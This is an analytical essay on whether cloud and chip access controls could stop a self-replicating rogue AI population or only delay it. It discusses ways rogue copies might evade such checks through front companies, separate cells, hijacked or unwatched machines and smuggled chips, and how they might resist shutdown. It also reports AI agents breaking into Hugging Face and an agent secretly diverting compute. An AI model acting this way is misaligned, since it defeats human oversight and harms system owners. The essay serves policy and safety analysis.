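# Can compute access controls prevent an AI takeover, or only buy time?

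## What compute access controls are and what they are meant to stop

Compute access controls are rules and technical checks on who may use the chips that run artificial intelligence, and for what. Cloud providers, data-center operators and chip sellers apply them, either because a government requires it or under their own terms of business. Governments have used them mainly to keep advanced AI away from rival states. Some AI safety researchers have proposed also using them to stop AI systems that have escaped human control from copying themselves. Whether controls could prevent this permanently or only slow it depends on what such a system needs and on what a chip seller or cloud provider can detect.

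### Chips, weights and copies

Compute means the chips, and the time on them, needed to train or run an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on the data. The trained weights are in effect the model, and anyone with them and enough compute can run it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Running the finished model takes far fewer, and a developer can run many copies at once from the same weights. A copy here means one running instance and the hardware it occupies.

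Weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chips are harder to obtain. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why a government can control them: large clusters are easy to detect, an owner can physically keep people off the hardware, computing power is simple to measure, and a few firms dominate key steps of chip production. Detection is easy only at scale, because a cluster of thousands of chips draws a conspicuous amount of electricity and a few rented servers do not. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from governance entirely, to protect privacy.

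A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation and against their intentions. If one copied its weights out of its developer's servers, the copy could do nothing until it was loaded into the memory of suitable chips. Those chips would need electricity and cooling, and somebody would have to pay for both, perhaps the unwitting owner of a hacked server.

A rogue AI population (all the running copies, with whatever money and hardware they hold) would need four things, roughly in this order:

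1. Weights. The AI copies its own, or someone sets an open-weight model loose. Access controls barely touch this step. Cloud providers can help guard weights against theft, but no check on chips will bring back a file that has already left.
2. Hardware. The population rents, buys or hijacks chips. Access controls bear directly on renting and buying. They do much less about hijacking, because a hijacked machine already has an approved owner.
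3. Income. Rent falls due every month, so the copies must earn money or steal it. Access controls leave this step alone, except that they may raise the price of the hardware that the income has to cover.
4. Survival. Defenders will shut down the copies they find, and the population must start new ones at least as fast as it loses old ones. Access controls help the defenders if a provider can cut off a suspicious customer and if its records lead to other accounts.

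The copies then earn money and use it to rent hardware for more copies, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the ability to sustain this cycle without human help autonomous replication and adaptation, and they have begun to test models for it. An AI that misbehaves on authorised compute, the hardware on which its developer or a customer placed it, does not need to search for hardware.

### Where a control can act

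The most familiar control is the identity check. Before opening an account, a cloud provider asks who the customer is, verifies the answer and may ask what the compute is for. Banks run similar checks, known as know-your-customer (KYC). The provider learns the customer's name, means of payment and sometimes who owns the company, and it can refuse the application. But the check covers only the person or company opening the account, and the provider has little way of knowing who or what will use it afterwards. A rogue AI working through a willing human or a properly registered company would look much like any other customer.

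Once a customer has access, the provider can monitor how the hardware behaves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on usage. According to the paper, a provider could probably use these to tell large-scale training from the running of a finished model, and to work out how much compute each consumed. For now, a provider without access to the customer's code and data cannot confirm what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. So a provider might well notice a large model running around the clock and still not know whose weights it was using. The provider does have strong power to refuse service, since it can simply stop the machines. The paper lists a "computer worm-like AI system" among the cases for doing so, which is close to a description of a rogue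 population. It also warns that methods for classifying workloads still have to be made robust against customers who disguise what they are doing.

Under customer reporting, providers tell a government who is using a lot of compute, without refusing them service. The government can then link accounts that no single provider would connect. How much this reveals depends on the reporting threshold, which most proposals set with training in mind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites 10^25 operations as a typical initial ceiling for a training run. A population of AI copies that ran a finished model and trained nothing would never trigger such a threshold, however large it was.

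Further up the supply chain, a government can require a licence before a seller ships advanced chips. The licensing officer sees the buyer, the destination and the declared use, and can block the sale or attach conditions. These conditions can include identity checks on the people who later use the chips remotely. A US rule published in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) caps shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half of what the maker sells for use in the United States. It also requires the buyer to run know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant to list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

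Because AI chips can be moved after they are sold, the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a mechanism for tracking exported ones. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options: inspections of the facility, statements by the company, or a signal from the chip itself. All three would show where a chip is but not what is running on it. Accounts from the industry conflict on whether the strictest version would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says staff of the chip designer Nvidia told him in private that they could do it, though Nvidia has put nothing in writing. The weaker options have a loophole. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by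 the blogger Rehman (2026), points out that the bill mentions "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones, so an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand.

### The law in December 2026

US rules reach furthest, because US export law applies to chips that depend on US technology wherever they go. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement covers those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

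For years the same companies could still rent advanced compute through the cloud, because the Bureau did not regard cloud services as exports. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, traces this interpretation through advisory opinions back to 2009. IAPS calculates that if reports of Chinese firms' remote access are right, renting could raise China's supply of advanced compute by about 60 percent in 2026.

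The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this gap by regulating the hardware. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center in any country if the seller knows that the center will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies from the listed countries. Data centers must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. A center that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence, and a center that was already serving them has 90 days to get one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting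 conditions.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed used in US export law, at one data center or across several linked ones. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip first sold in 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is a small number for a company training a frontier model. A young rogue population renting a few dozen chips in each of several places would stay far below the threshold, and the rule would not apply anyway unless the population's cover company had ties to a listed country.

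A general identity check on cloud customers would come closer to what a defence against rogue AI needs, and the United States has proposed one. The Commerce Department put forward the rule in January 2024. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification program, let the Department bar certain foreign users, and make providers report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two presidential orders, one on cyberattacks from 2021 and President Biden's order on AI from 2023, which is no longer in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed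 and not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. The identity checks that US rules do require are therefore tied to particular chip exports. Even the 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would have missed a rogue AI with an American front.

Two bills would go further than the present rules. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026), but the Senate does not appear to have passed it. The act would give the Bureau explicit power over remote access, whereas the November rule has to work through the movement of chips. The second bill, the Chip Security Act, is one of several chip bills that supporters want included in the annual defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed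 such measures on 3 December.

The US has dropped broader schemes. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, unusually, for some model weights. It was never enforced, and the November rule formally removed it. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft that would have required approval for advanced chip exports worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

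Judging by their stated purposes, these rules were not written with rogue AI in mind. The November rule's background section lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as threats from foreign states and companies. The 2024 proposal, as summarized by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was about foreign malicious actors using US cloud services. The Chip Security Act is about smuggling. Researchers' proposals, including one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, do cite loss of human control as a motive. But the "pause button" in that proposal is meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, and a cap on training runs does not stop an existing model from running more copies of itself.

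### Preventing takeover and buying time

An AI takeover means AI systems gaining power that humans, even acting together, can no longer take back. Suppose a takeover would require at least N* rogue AI copies at a given level of ability. Nobody knows what N* is, but it would fall as each copy became more capable and rise as human defences improved.

Access controls prevent takeover if they keep the population from ever reaching the size or capability it would need, so that the number of copies stays below N*. They buy time if the population would reach N* at time T without controls and still reaches it with them, but at T + D. This holds however long the delay D is. The distinction matters most when defenders use the delay to find and destroy the population. In that case the defenders' work averted the takeover, because the same delay would still have ended in takeover if they had done nothing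 with it.

There are three positions in this debate. Some people think compute is scarce and easy enough to guard that controls could permanently keep a population of rogue AIs below the size it would need to take over. Others think controls make hardware more expensive and slow the population's growth, but that it will eventually reach that size if it can still grow. And some argue that controls miss the most dangerous systems, because those would already be running on authorised compute or would be capable enough to get around the checks.

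## The case that scarce compute is a lasting limit

The best-known version of this argument comes from a 2024 online exchange between Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Segerie and a coauthor had warned that self-copying AI could become impossible to remove. Segerie expected an AI that could pay for its own computing power to multiply until its numbers levelled off. He thought it would by then be like a virus that never quite dies out, and that natural selection would favour the copies best at surviving and gaining power. Ngo replied that he did not find this a very compelling threat.

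Ngo considered an AI operating at the fringes of society while people kept trying to find it and shut it down. To avoid falling behind the AI that everyone else was using, it would have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models, with far less compute. Getting more compute means spending more money, and an operation that spends millions of dollars has to fool the police and everyone it does business with. Running more copies gets more work done but also leaves more traces. Ngo granted that it is hard to stop an AI from making money through crime, but he thought it relatively easy to stop the AI from spending that money on compute.

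He limited the claim to AI of roughly human ability or slightly above. He accepted that a superintelligence could manage all of this, that a weaker AI population might survive as a nuisance, and that some people might die. He compared the weaker population to North Korea's weapons program in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea would be a problem, but a much smaller one, and it would fall further behind every year.

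The constant pursuit is not certain. Another participant in the exchange put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60 percent. They knew of no law against an AI running itself if it otherwise behaves legally, and shutting one down abroad could take the agreement of dozens of governments. An AI that ran a small online business and hurt nobody might attract little attention. Ngo thought the reaction would depend on scale, which seems right, but then the pressure he describes may be weak while there are few such AIs.

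### How large the disadvantage is

The research group Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A rogue AI population with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have had about 0.25% as much.

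Renting even 10,000 H100s would be expensive for a fugitive AI. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that $250,000 a year would be 15 times the current spot price of an H100 (the price of renting one at short notice). At today's price, then, one H100 rents for roughly $17,000 a year, and 10,000 rent for about $170 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives newer estimates for each of five developers, also as of the end of 2025.

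| Compute in use, December 2025 | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | 10,000 as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 0.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 0.8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.0 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.6 |
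| All five | about 6.1 million | | 0.16 |
| Operational worldwide | about 16 million | | 0.06 |

The ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, which do not disclose how much of their hardware goes to their AI labs, but the conclusion holds for any value within them. According to Epoch AI, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. By that estimate, 10,000 would support at most one training run on the scale of GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

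Developers' compute is also growing. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. To keep its 0.6 percent against a rival growing that fast, the population would need 40,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 160,000 after two. Renting 160,000 would cost about $2.7 billion a year at today's prices. It is hard to see how anyone could spend that much on chips without being noticed, and Ngo's argument is most convincing on this point.

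Competition for chips could make compute harder to get for everyone outside the leading companies. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and hold about 80 percent within five years. Dwarkesh Patel expects smarter models to push up the price of compute, because whoever owns the best model can earn the most from each chip and so can bid the most. If one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, he argues, it ought to rent for over $250,000 a year. A rogue AI would be outbid unless its model was equally good and could earn as much.

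Ngo's argument has a serious gap, though, because he assumed that a rogue AI would have to make its own improvements. One commenter asked why it could not steal the developers' progress instead, and it may not even need to steal. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model had the hacking ability of the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. A population of rogue AIs that switched to each new open-weight release would stay about that far behind without training anything. It would never lead, so Ngo's conclusion that it would not overtake the developers still holds. But it would not fall steadily further behind either, and each copy would keep getting more capable. However, the new weights may not share the rogue AI's goals, so an AI that replaced its own weights with them would pass on its money and instructions but perhaps little else.

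### Earning a living against larger rivals

Small scale makes it harder to earn money as well as to train models. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 post about AI agents that pay their own way, argues that a lone AI could not survive even with the best open-weight model. Companies run copies of the same model with cheaper chips, storage and electricity, and they already have customers. Any firm that wants another AI worker can start one for less than the lone AI pays to stay running. The commenter does not think crime would help, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run their own copies and have the same advantages on a smaller scale.

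This argument works only where prices are close to costs. Dwarkesh Patel puts Anthropic's margin on running its Fable model at probably more than 80 percent, which means that customers pay at least five times what the computing costs. An AI population with stolen weights of that quality could pay well over the usual rate for hardware and still undercut the company. If it ran an open-weight model instead, it would compete with every firm hosting that model, and the commenter is probably right about that case. The argument also doesn't apply to fraud and extortion, where honest competitors do not drive down the returns, or to a population that hijacks its hardware and so pays no rent.

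### Hiding and growing at the same time

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a short post by Alexey Turchin, argues that a rogue AI's aims conflict. It has to hide, improve itself, and gather money, allies and compute. Large training runs and gathering resources both make it easier to detect, and gathering resources also takes effort away from self-improvement. If it only hides, it gains no advantage over other AIs and cannot take over. It could do these things in turn, hiding first and growing later, but that would take longer than it would for an AI with unlimited compute. Turchin says this would be fine in a static world. In the real world, a rogue AI is like a start-up that must also conceal its owners and final goals while its rivals keep advancing.

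A reader objected that secret training runs are not hard, since two AI start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, train models without the public learning any details. Turchin called this a good point but answered that the companies renting data centers to these start-ups presumably know who they are. A rogue AI would therefore need a front that its data center provider would accept as an AI company. Once it had one, a large and secretive training run would look quite normal. How hard it is for a rogue AI to train a model while hiding thus depends on how well providers check their customers' identities.

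The conflict between hiding and size may also be avoidable. Hjalmar Wijk, in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, answered Ngo by imagining a population split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own security arrangements, so that finding one would not expose the rest. If 100 cells split 10,000 H100s evenly, each would rent 100 chips for about $1.7 million a year, which is unremarkable for a start-up. The size of each cell would then be what attracts attention, and the total could grow by adding cells.

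But splitting up makes it much harder to train a new model. An H100 in training performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so all 10,000 chips working together would reach 10^25 operations, a commonly proposed ceiling for a single training run, in about a month. A cell of 100 would take about eight years. The cells could still download better models or make small adjustments to an existing one, which takes far less compute. Turchin's conflict is therefore real for a rogue AI trying to build its own successor, but much milder for one that is only making more copies of itself.

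### Whether the sellers could shut it out

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, which supports Ngo's claim that compute is easy to police. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google has about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Good identity checks at these five companies would put most of the world's supply out of easy reach. But the remaining 29 percent is nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and a population of 10,000 would need less than 0.2 percent of that.

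Wijk doubted that anyone could completely cut rogue AIs off from chips in a world like that of 2024. They could pay people to buy chips in shops, have online orders delivered to intermediaries, or set up fake start-ups. Another participant reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. But Wijk largely agreed with Ngo about scale. He thought the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply, and that their position would worsen as producers handled newer and better chips more carefully. He said he was not predicting that rogue AIs could get 5 percent of all chips.

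This concession is valuable because it comes from someone arguing that rogue AI would be difficult to eliminate. But it is also a forecast about how carefully people will behave, and the record of export controls is not encouraging. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Even at $100,000 a chip, far more than an H100 costs, that would buy 30,000 chips, three times the population considered here. The smugglers were presumably supplying companies that had their own premises and electricity, and a rogue AI would have to arrange both through people it could trust. Still, the chips moved despite a determined US effort to stop them.

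### Whether a small share prevents takeover

Suppose that sellers keep rogue AI from ever holding more than 1 percent of the world's operational compute. At the end of 2025, that would have been about 160,000 H100-equivalents, roughly one and a half times what OpenAI was using two years earlier. A rogue AI population could have far less compute than every developer and still exceed N*, the number of copies that a takeover would require.

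Serious harm takes far fewer copies. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and others at the AI evaluator METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and found that about 700 agents took part. The agents were running on authorised compute, so checks on renting chips would not have stopped them, but the case suggests roughly how many agents a major intrusion requires.

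Survival alone takes even fewer. If a population becomes easier to find as it grows, the pressure Ngo describes would tend to leave a small hidden population rather than none. Such a population might not need to buy anything. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm in the laboratory that ran open-weight models on the machines it had broken into.

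Proponents of the scarcity view can reply that an AI could persist and cause harm without taking over, and that compute matters as much in a conflict as in a race. If the five developers spent 1 percent of their compute on defence, they would have about 61,000 H100-equivalents against the population's 10,000, and would be running better models. Ngo also noted that renting servers is a fairly ordinary skill, whereas plausible routes to disaster involve expert or superhuman hacking. An AI might be able to rent servers long before it could hack at that level, and in the meantime defenders could use stronger AI to fix the weaknesses it would need to exploit.

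I think that's a good reply for hacking, provided developers actually use the compute and the owners of vulnerable machines install the patches.

Other routes to power depend less on compute. A population of AIs might bribe or blackmail officials, recruit human followers, or steal a better model from a developer, and nobody in the exchange estimated how many chips any of these would take. Ngo worried more about AI subverting important institutions than about AI copying itself. But he expected the danger to come from deliberately deployed models, which would already have the access that an escaped model lacks.

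A small population could also wait for developers to slow down or for hardware to improve. Scarce compute prevents takeover permanently only if N* stays above the largest population that can remain hidden, even as each chip becomes able to run more capable copies.

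## The case that access controls can only delay

A rogue AI population too small to take over might still be impossible to get rid of, and some people expect it to become more dangerous the longer it lasts. On this view, access controls only slow the population down. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) begins with the money an AI could earn. Suppose a chip costs $1 an hour to rent. An AI that can reliably earn $1 an hour pays for itself, and one that earns $2 can pay for a second copy. The second copy earns money too, so the population can keep doubling until something slows it.

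There are only hints so far that AI systems might try to fund themselves. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), David Krueger cites a Chinese AI agent that secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Renting its own hardware with the proceeds would be a much bigger step for an AI.

### Why a population could outlast a purge

Segerie thought the number of copies would probably level off, but getting rid of them would then be far too disruptive. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Cloud providers could restart all their machines, but copies might lie dormant on other computers, and anyone who had downloaded the model could launch it again. Shutting down the internet would badly hurt people because cities depend on it for their food supply. In an assessment for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer also concludes that an internet shutdown would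 severely disrupt society and would probably not be fully effective. By Segerie's reasoning, a purge has to be complete because the copies can spread again from a single place.

Finding every copy of an AI would be hard even if defenders were very likely to find each one. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99 percent chance of finding each, independently of the others. On average they would miss ten, and their chance of finding them all would be about 0.004 percent. Even with a 99.9 percent chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding them all would be only about 37 percent.

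But one surviving copy is much less dangerous than a thousand. It may have lost its money, accounts and any human helpers, and would have to regain them. If defenders could repeat the purge every time the population grew, they might keep it below N* indefinitely without eradicating it.

Wijk also argued, on different grounds, that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Many untracked chips are already in circulation, and some countries might keep their rules loose, perhaps to attract AI talent from stricter ones. He imagined the AIs operating in separate cells, which would also be hard to eliminate, and noted that insurgencies and hacker networks have survived very large efforts to destroy them. He thought none of this would require superhuman ability, though much of it would be challenging.

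The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), observes that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. That supports Segerie's point about how hard eradication is. But vaccines and sanitation keep most of the remaining diseases from threatening civilisation.

### What identity checks would change

Both sides of this debate expect controls to help early on. Épiphanie Gédéon, who was planning further work on the subject with Segerie, thought that all providers could adopt know-your-customer checks right away, and that these would greatly slow the first steps of a self-copying AI. Segerie agreed that defences of some kind would slow it a lot, but doubted that identity checks would solve the problem completely. He thought an AI that could hide on ordinary laptops and get some people to cooperate would be really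 hard to shut down. The only solution he could see was a "pivotal act", a drastic step that changes the whole situation at once, and he disliked that idea.

He was also unsure that anyone would respond in time. Most AI development is beneficial, and rules strict enough to stop harmful self-copying agents would also hinder useful ones. He expected people to react to something like ChaosGPT, a 2023 chatbot experiment whose creator gave it the goal of destroying humanity, but a quieter AI might provoke no reaction. Gédéon also worried that people might not notice a spreading AI because they had little incentive to look for it.

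If Segerie and Gédéon are right, identity checks help most while a rogue population still has few copies and little money. A government that waited for a serious incident before requiring them would lose much of the benefit. Segerie himself had not decided whether to recommend them. In a reply in *All of Jonathan Claybrough's Comments + Replies*, he listed "Is KYC something we should advocate for?" among the questions he deliberately left out of his post because his views on them kept changing.

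### From survival to takeover

The argument that controls only delay a takeover combines three claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The record of chip smuggling makes it hard to dispute that controls leak. Wijk's reasons make it plausible that the leaks would let a rogue population survive, at least on a small scale, though this is less certain.

Survival leads to takeover only if the population keeps becoming more powerful relative to the people trying to stop it. If 500 copies stay at 500 and never improve, they are no closer to takeover after ten years than on the first day, unless human defences get worse. If defences get better, N* rises and the population falls further short of it.

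Wijk defended only the claim about survival. He thought a takeover, or even significant damage, would probably require rogue AIs to have much greater abilities, many more resources, or a position that humans had already given them, for example in the military. Public warnings are often less careful. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. He described a network of hijacked machines causing billions of dollars in damage, which would be a very bad cyberattack but one that people could recover from.

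Segerie wrote that the world might be stuck forever with a destructive AI that was "pretty annoying" and would kill people, but was not an existential threat. In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, Ngo replied that this harm was incredibly small compared with the benefits of AI. He added that a problem that might arise after an indefinite number of years did not justify saying that humanity was approaching a point of no return, or that without a treaty "we are screwed". Segerie conceded that this language was a bit too much, but still considered "no return" fair because a self-copying AI might be very hard to stop once loose.

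In his original post, Segerie put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60 percent if AI becomes able to copy itself and adapt fully, which for him includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. He gave no probability for AI getting that far. Someone who accepted his 60 percent but thought full adaptation only 50 percent likely would put the risk by this route at 30 percent. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will get that far, since an AI that can resist shutdown has already beaten most of the defences in question. Segerie thought that early versions, which could adapt only partially, would probably be very dumb, and that people could stop them if they caused too much disruption.

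His expectation of a plateau also matters here, because if the number of copies levels off below N*, a takeover would have to come from better copies. Gédéon thought the disagreement was mainly about two points, whether a rogue AI's abilities and drive for power level off or grow exponentially, and how long a takeover would then take. He was very unsure about the first and could imagine many cases in which the AI stagnated.

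Copies might get better by deliberately improving themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant in the exchange, thought the situation would look reasonably scary if an AI able to sustain itself had even "moderately potent" skill at improving itself. Ngo disagreed because the population would have so much less compute than the leading developers. Segerie then suggested that the population might not have to do the work, since a rogue AI could use whatever open-source developers publish. Those developers keep finding ways to make models smaller and cheaper and to spread one model across several machines, and they have strong commercial reasons to continue.

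This is Segerie's best reply, and it fits with how closely open-weight models have followed the leading ones. But it does not show that the population would gain on the defenders, who can use the same free improvements and usually have better models. The outcome depends on whether the defenders' improvements reach the systems a rogue AI would attack. For example, a hospital running ten-year-old software gets little protection from a better model in another organization's data center.

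### Whether selection would favour power

Segerie also expected natural selection to push a surviving population toward takeover. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives three conditions for natural selection, following the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others.

Copies of a single model start out identical. They would diverge if some of them adjusted their weights, rewrote their instructions, kept different notes or switched to another model. They could easily pass on these changes, because a program can copy a file exactly. Defenders would find some copies sooner than others, so some variants would spread faster. A rogue population could therefore evolve if its copies changed and saved their changes.

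Segerie relied on the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) that selfish variants usually have an advantage over those that are altruistic toward other species. Hendrycks focused mainly on companies and militaries that compete by handing more and more work to AI. An AI that made itself indispensable to a company would spread because people wanted it. Fugitive copies are in a very different environment, so selection could favour different traits.

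Defenders would tend to remove the copies they noticed, leaving those that were hard to notice. Segerie gives the example of a simulation of evolution in which playing dead was a way to escape elimination. But playing dead helps an AI survive and doesn't give it power. Copies that tried to gather hardware or influence would be easier to find, so constant pursuit might favour copies that did neither. Selection would favour seizing power only if power protected copies better than hiding did, which could happen if defenders stopped looking or if some copies gained influential human protectors.

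Ngo objected that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. Suppose 1 percent of copies start with a trait that helps them avoid removal, and all copies reproduce at the same rate. If defenders remove 10 percent of ordinary copies each month but only 5 percent of those with the trait, copies with the trait will take about seven years to make up half the population, and AI developers can do a great deal in that time. But if defenders remove half of the ordinary copies each month, and still only 5 percent of the others, it takes about seven months. So a harsher crackdown that still misses the copies with the trait makes the population resistant sooner.

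Segerie accepted that selection is slower than design, which is why he turned to open-source developers as the main source of improvement. Others think AI evolution could be much faster than biological evolution. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry study AI systems whose parts and learning rules can evolve. According to a summary of the paper by the research network HUN-REN, such systems could pass on traits they acquire during their lifetime and improve themselves by design, without waiting for random mutations. That would be faster, but most of the improvement would then come from the AI's skill as a designer, and a population with little compute could apply less of that skill. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that selection would still act on any new code an AI wrote. This seems true, but selection could still be slow,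 and it might not favour power.

The main criticism of Hendrycks, made by Boudry and Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*, offers limited reassurance about rogue AI. They compare AI development to domestication. People breed animals for docility and can likewise choose to copy obedient AIs and discard aggressive ones, so competition need not produce selfish machines. This argument depends on humans deciding which AIs reproduce, and humans do not control that in a rogue population. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without supervision, but they do not concede this about AIs of roughly human ability, the kind that Wijk and Ngo were discussing.

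Müller and colleagues think evolving AI might be dangerous long before it reaches human level. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in the open without them. They mainly recommend central human control over AI reproduction, which HUN-REN's summary says must be "absolute and complete". No access control now in force or before the US Congress comes close to that.

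### Copies on hardware nobody watches

Strict cloud providers might also drive rogue copies elsewhere. Export controls similarly led some Chinese companies, reportedly, to rent advanced chips instead of buying them. A rogue AI that could not open a cloud account might end up in a country with weaker rules, or on machines whose owners did not know it was there.

Running on scattered machines would probably slow the AI down. These machines tend to be older and less reliable, and the connections between them are slower. Many could run only a smaller model, so each copy might be less capable and a takeover would require more of them. Maintaining the machines would also take time that the copies could otherwise spend earning money.

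But defenders would lose the help of a cloud provider that keeps records and can switch off the machines. AI developers are building similar defences for the systems they run. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are experimenting with layered protections that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents involved and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI wants its system to handle severe cases without waiting for a person. These defences don't reach a copy on somebody else's hardware. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that there would then be "no one to turn you off". Either the AI would be paying for the service itself, or the people paying would not know about it.

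Strict checks slow the growth of a population of AI copies only if they lower the rate at which it adds copies by more than they lower the rate at which it loses them. Suppose, for illustration, that a population renting from clouds adds 20 percent a month and loses 15 percent, and that strict checks push it onto unwatched machines, where it adds 6 percent and loses 2 percent. The checks cut the rate of new copies by more than two-thirds, but net growth falls only from 5 percent a month to 4. If the population on unwatched machines instead added 2 percent a month and lost 2 percent, the same checks would stop its growth.

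Nobody has measured these rates for rogue AI, so it is unclear which example is closer to the truth. But if refused customers go elsewhere, refusing every doubtful one may not be the best policy. A provider that let a suspicious account run for a while and watched it closely might trace its payments and find other copies of the AI. This works only if the provider recognises the account as suspicious.

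## The case that controls miss the most dangerous systems

The AIs discussed so far had escaped from their developers and needed somewhere to run. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, might never need to escape, because its developer already pays for its chips and electricity and gives it work to do. An AI far more capable than humans might also get through checks that would stop a weaker one.

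### How Ngo combines this with scarcity

Richard Ngo argued that scarce compute would keep rogue AI weak, but he expected people to be running millions of other models on purpose while escaped AIs struggled to survive. Some of those models might be misaligned, and some would be doing very sensitive work, such as improving AI itself.

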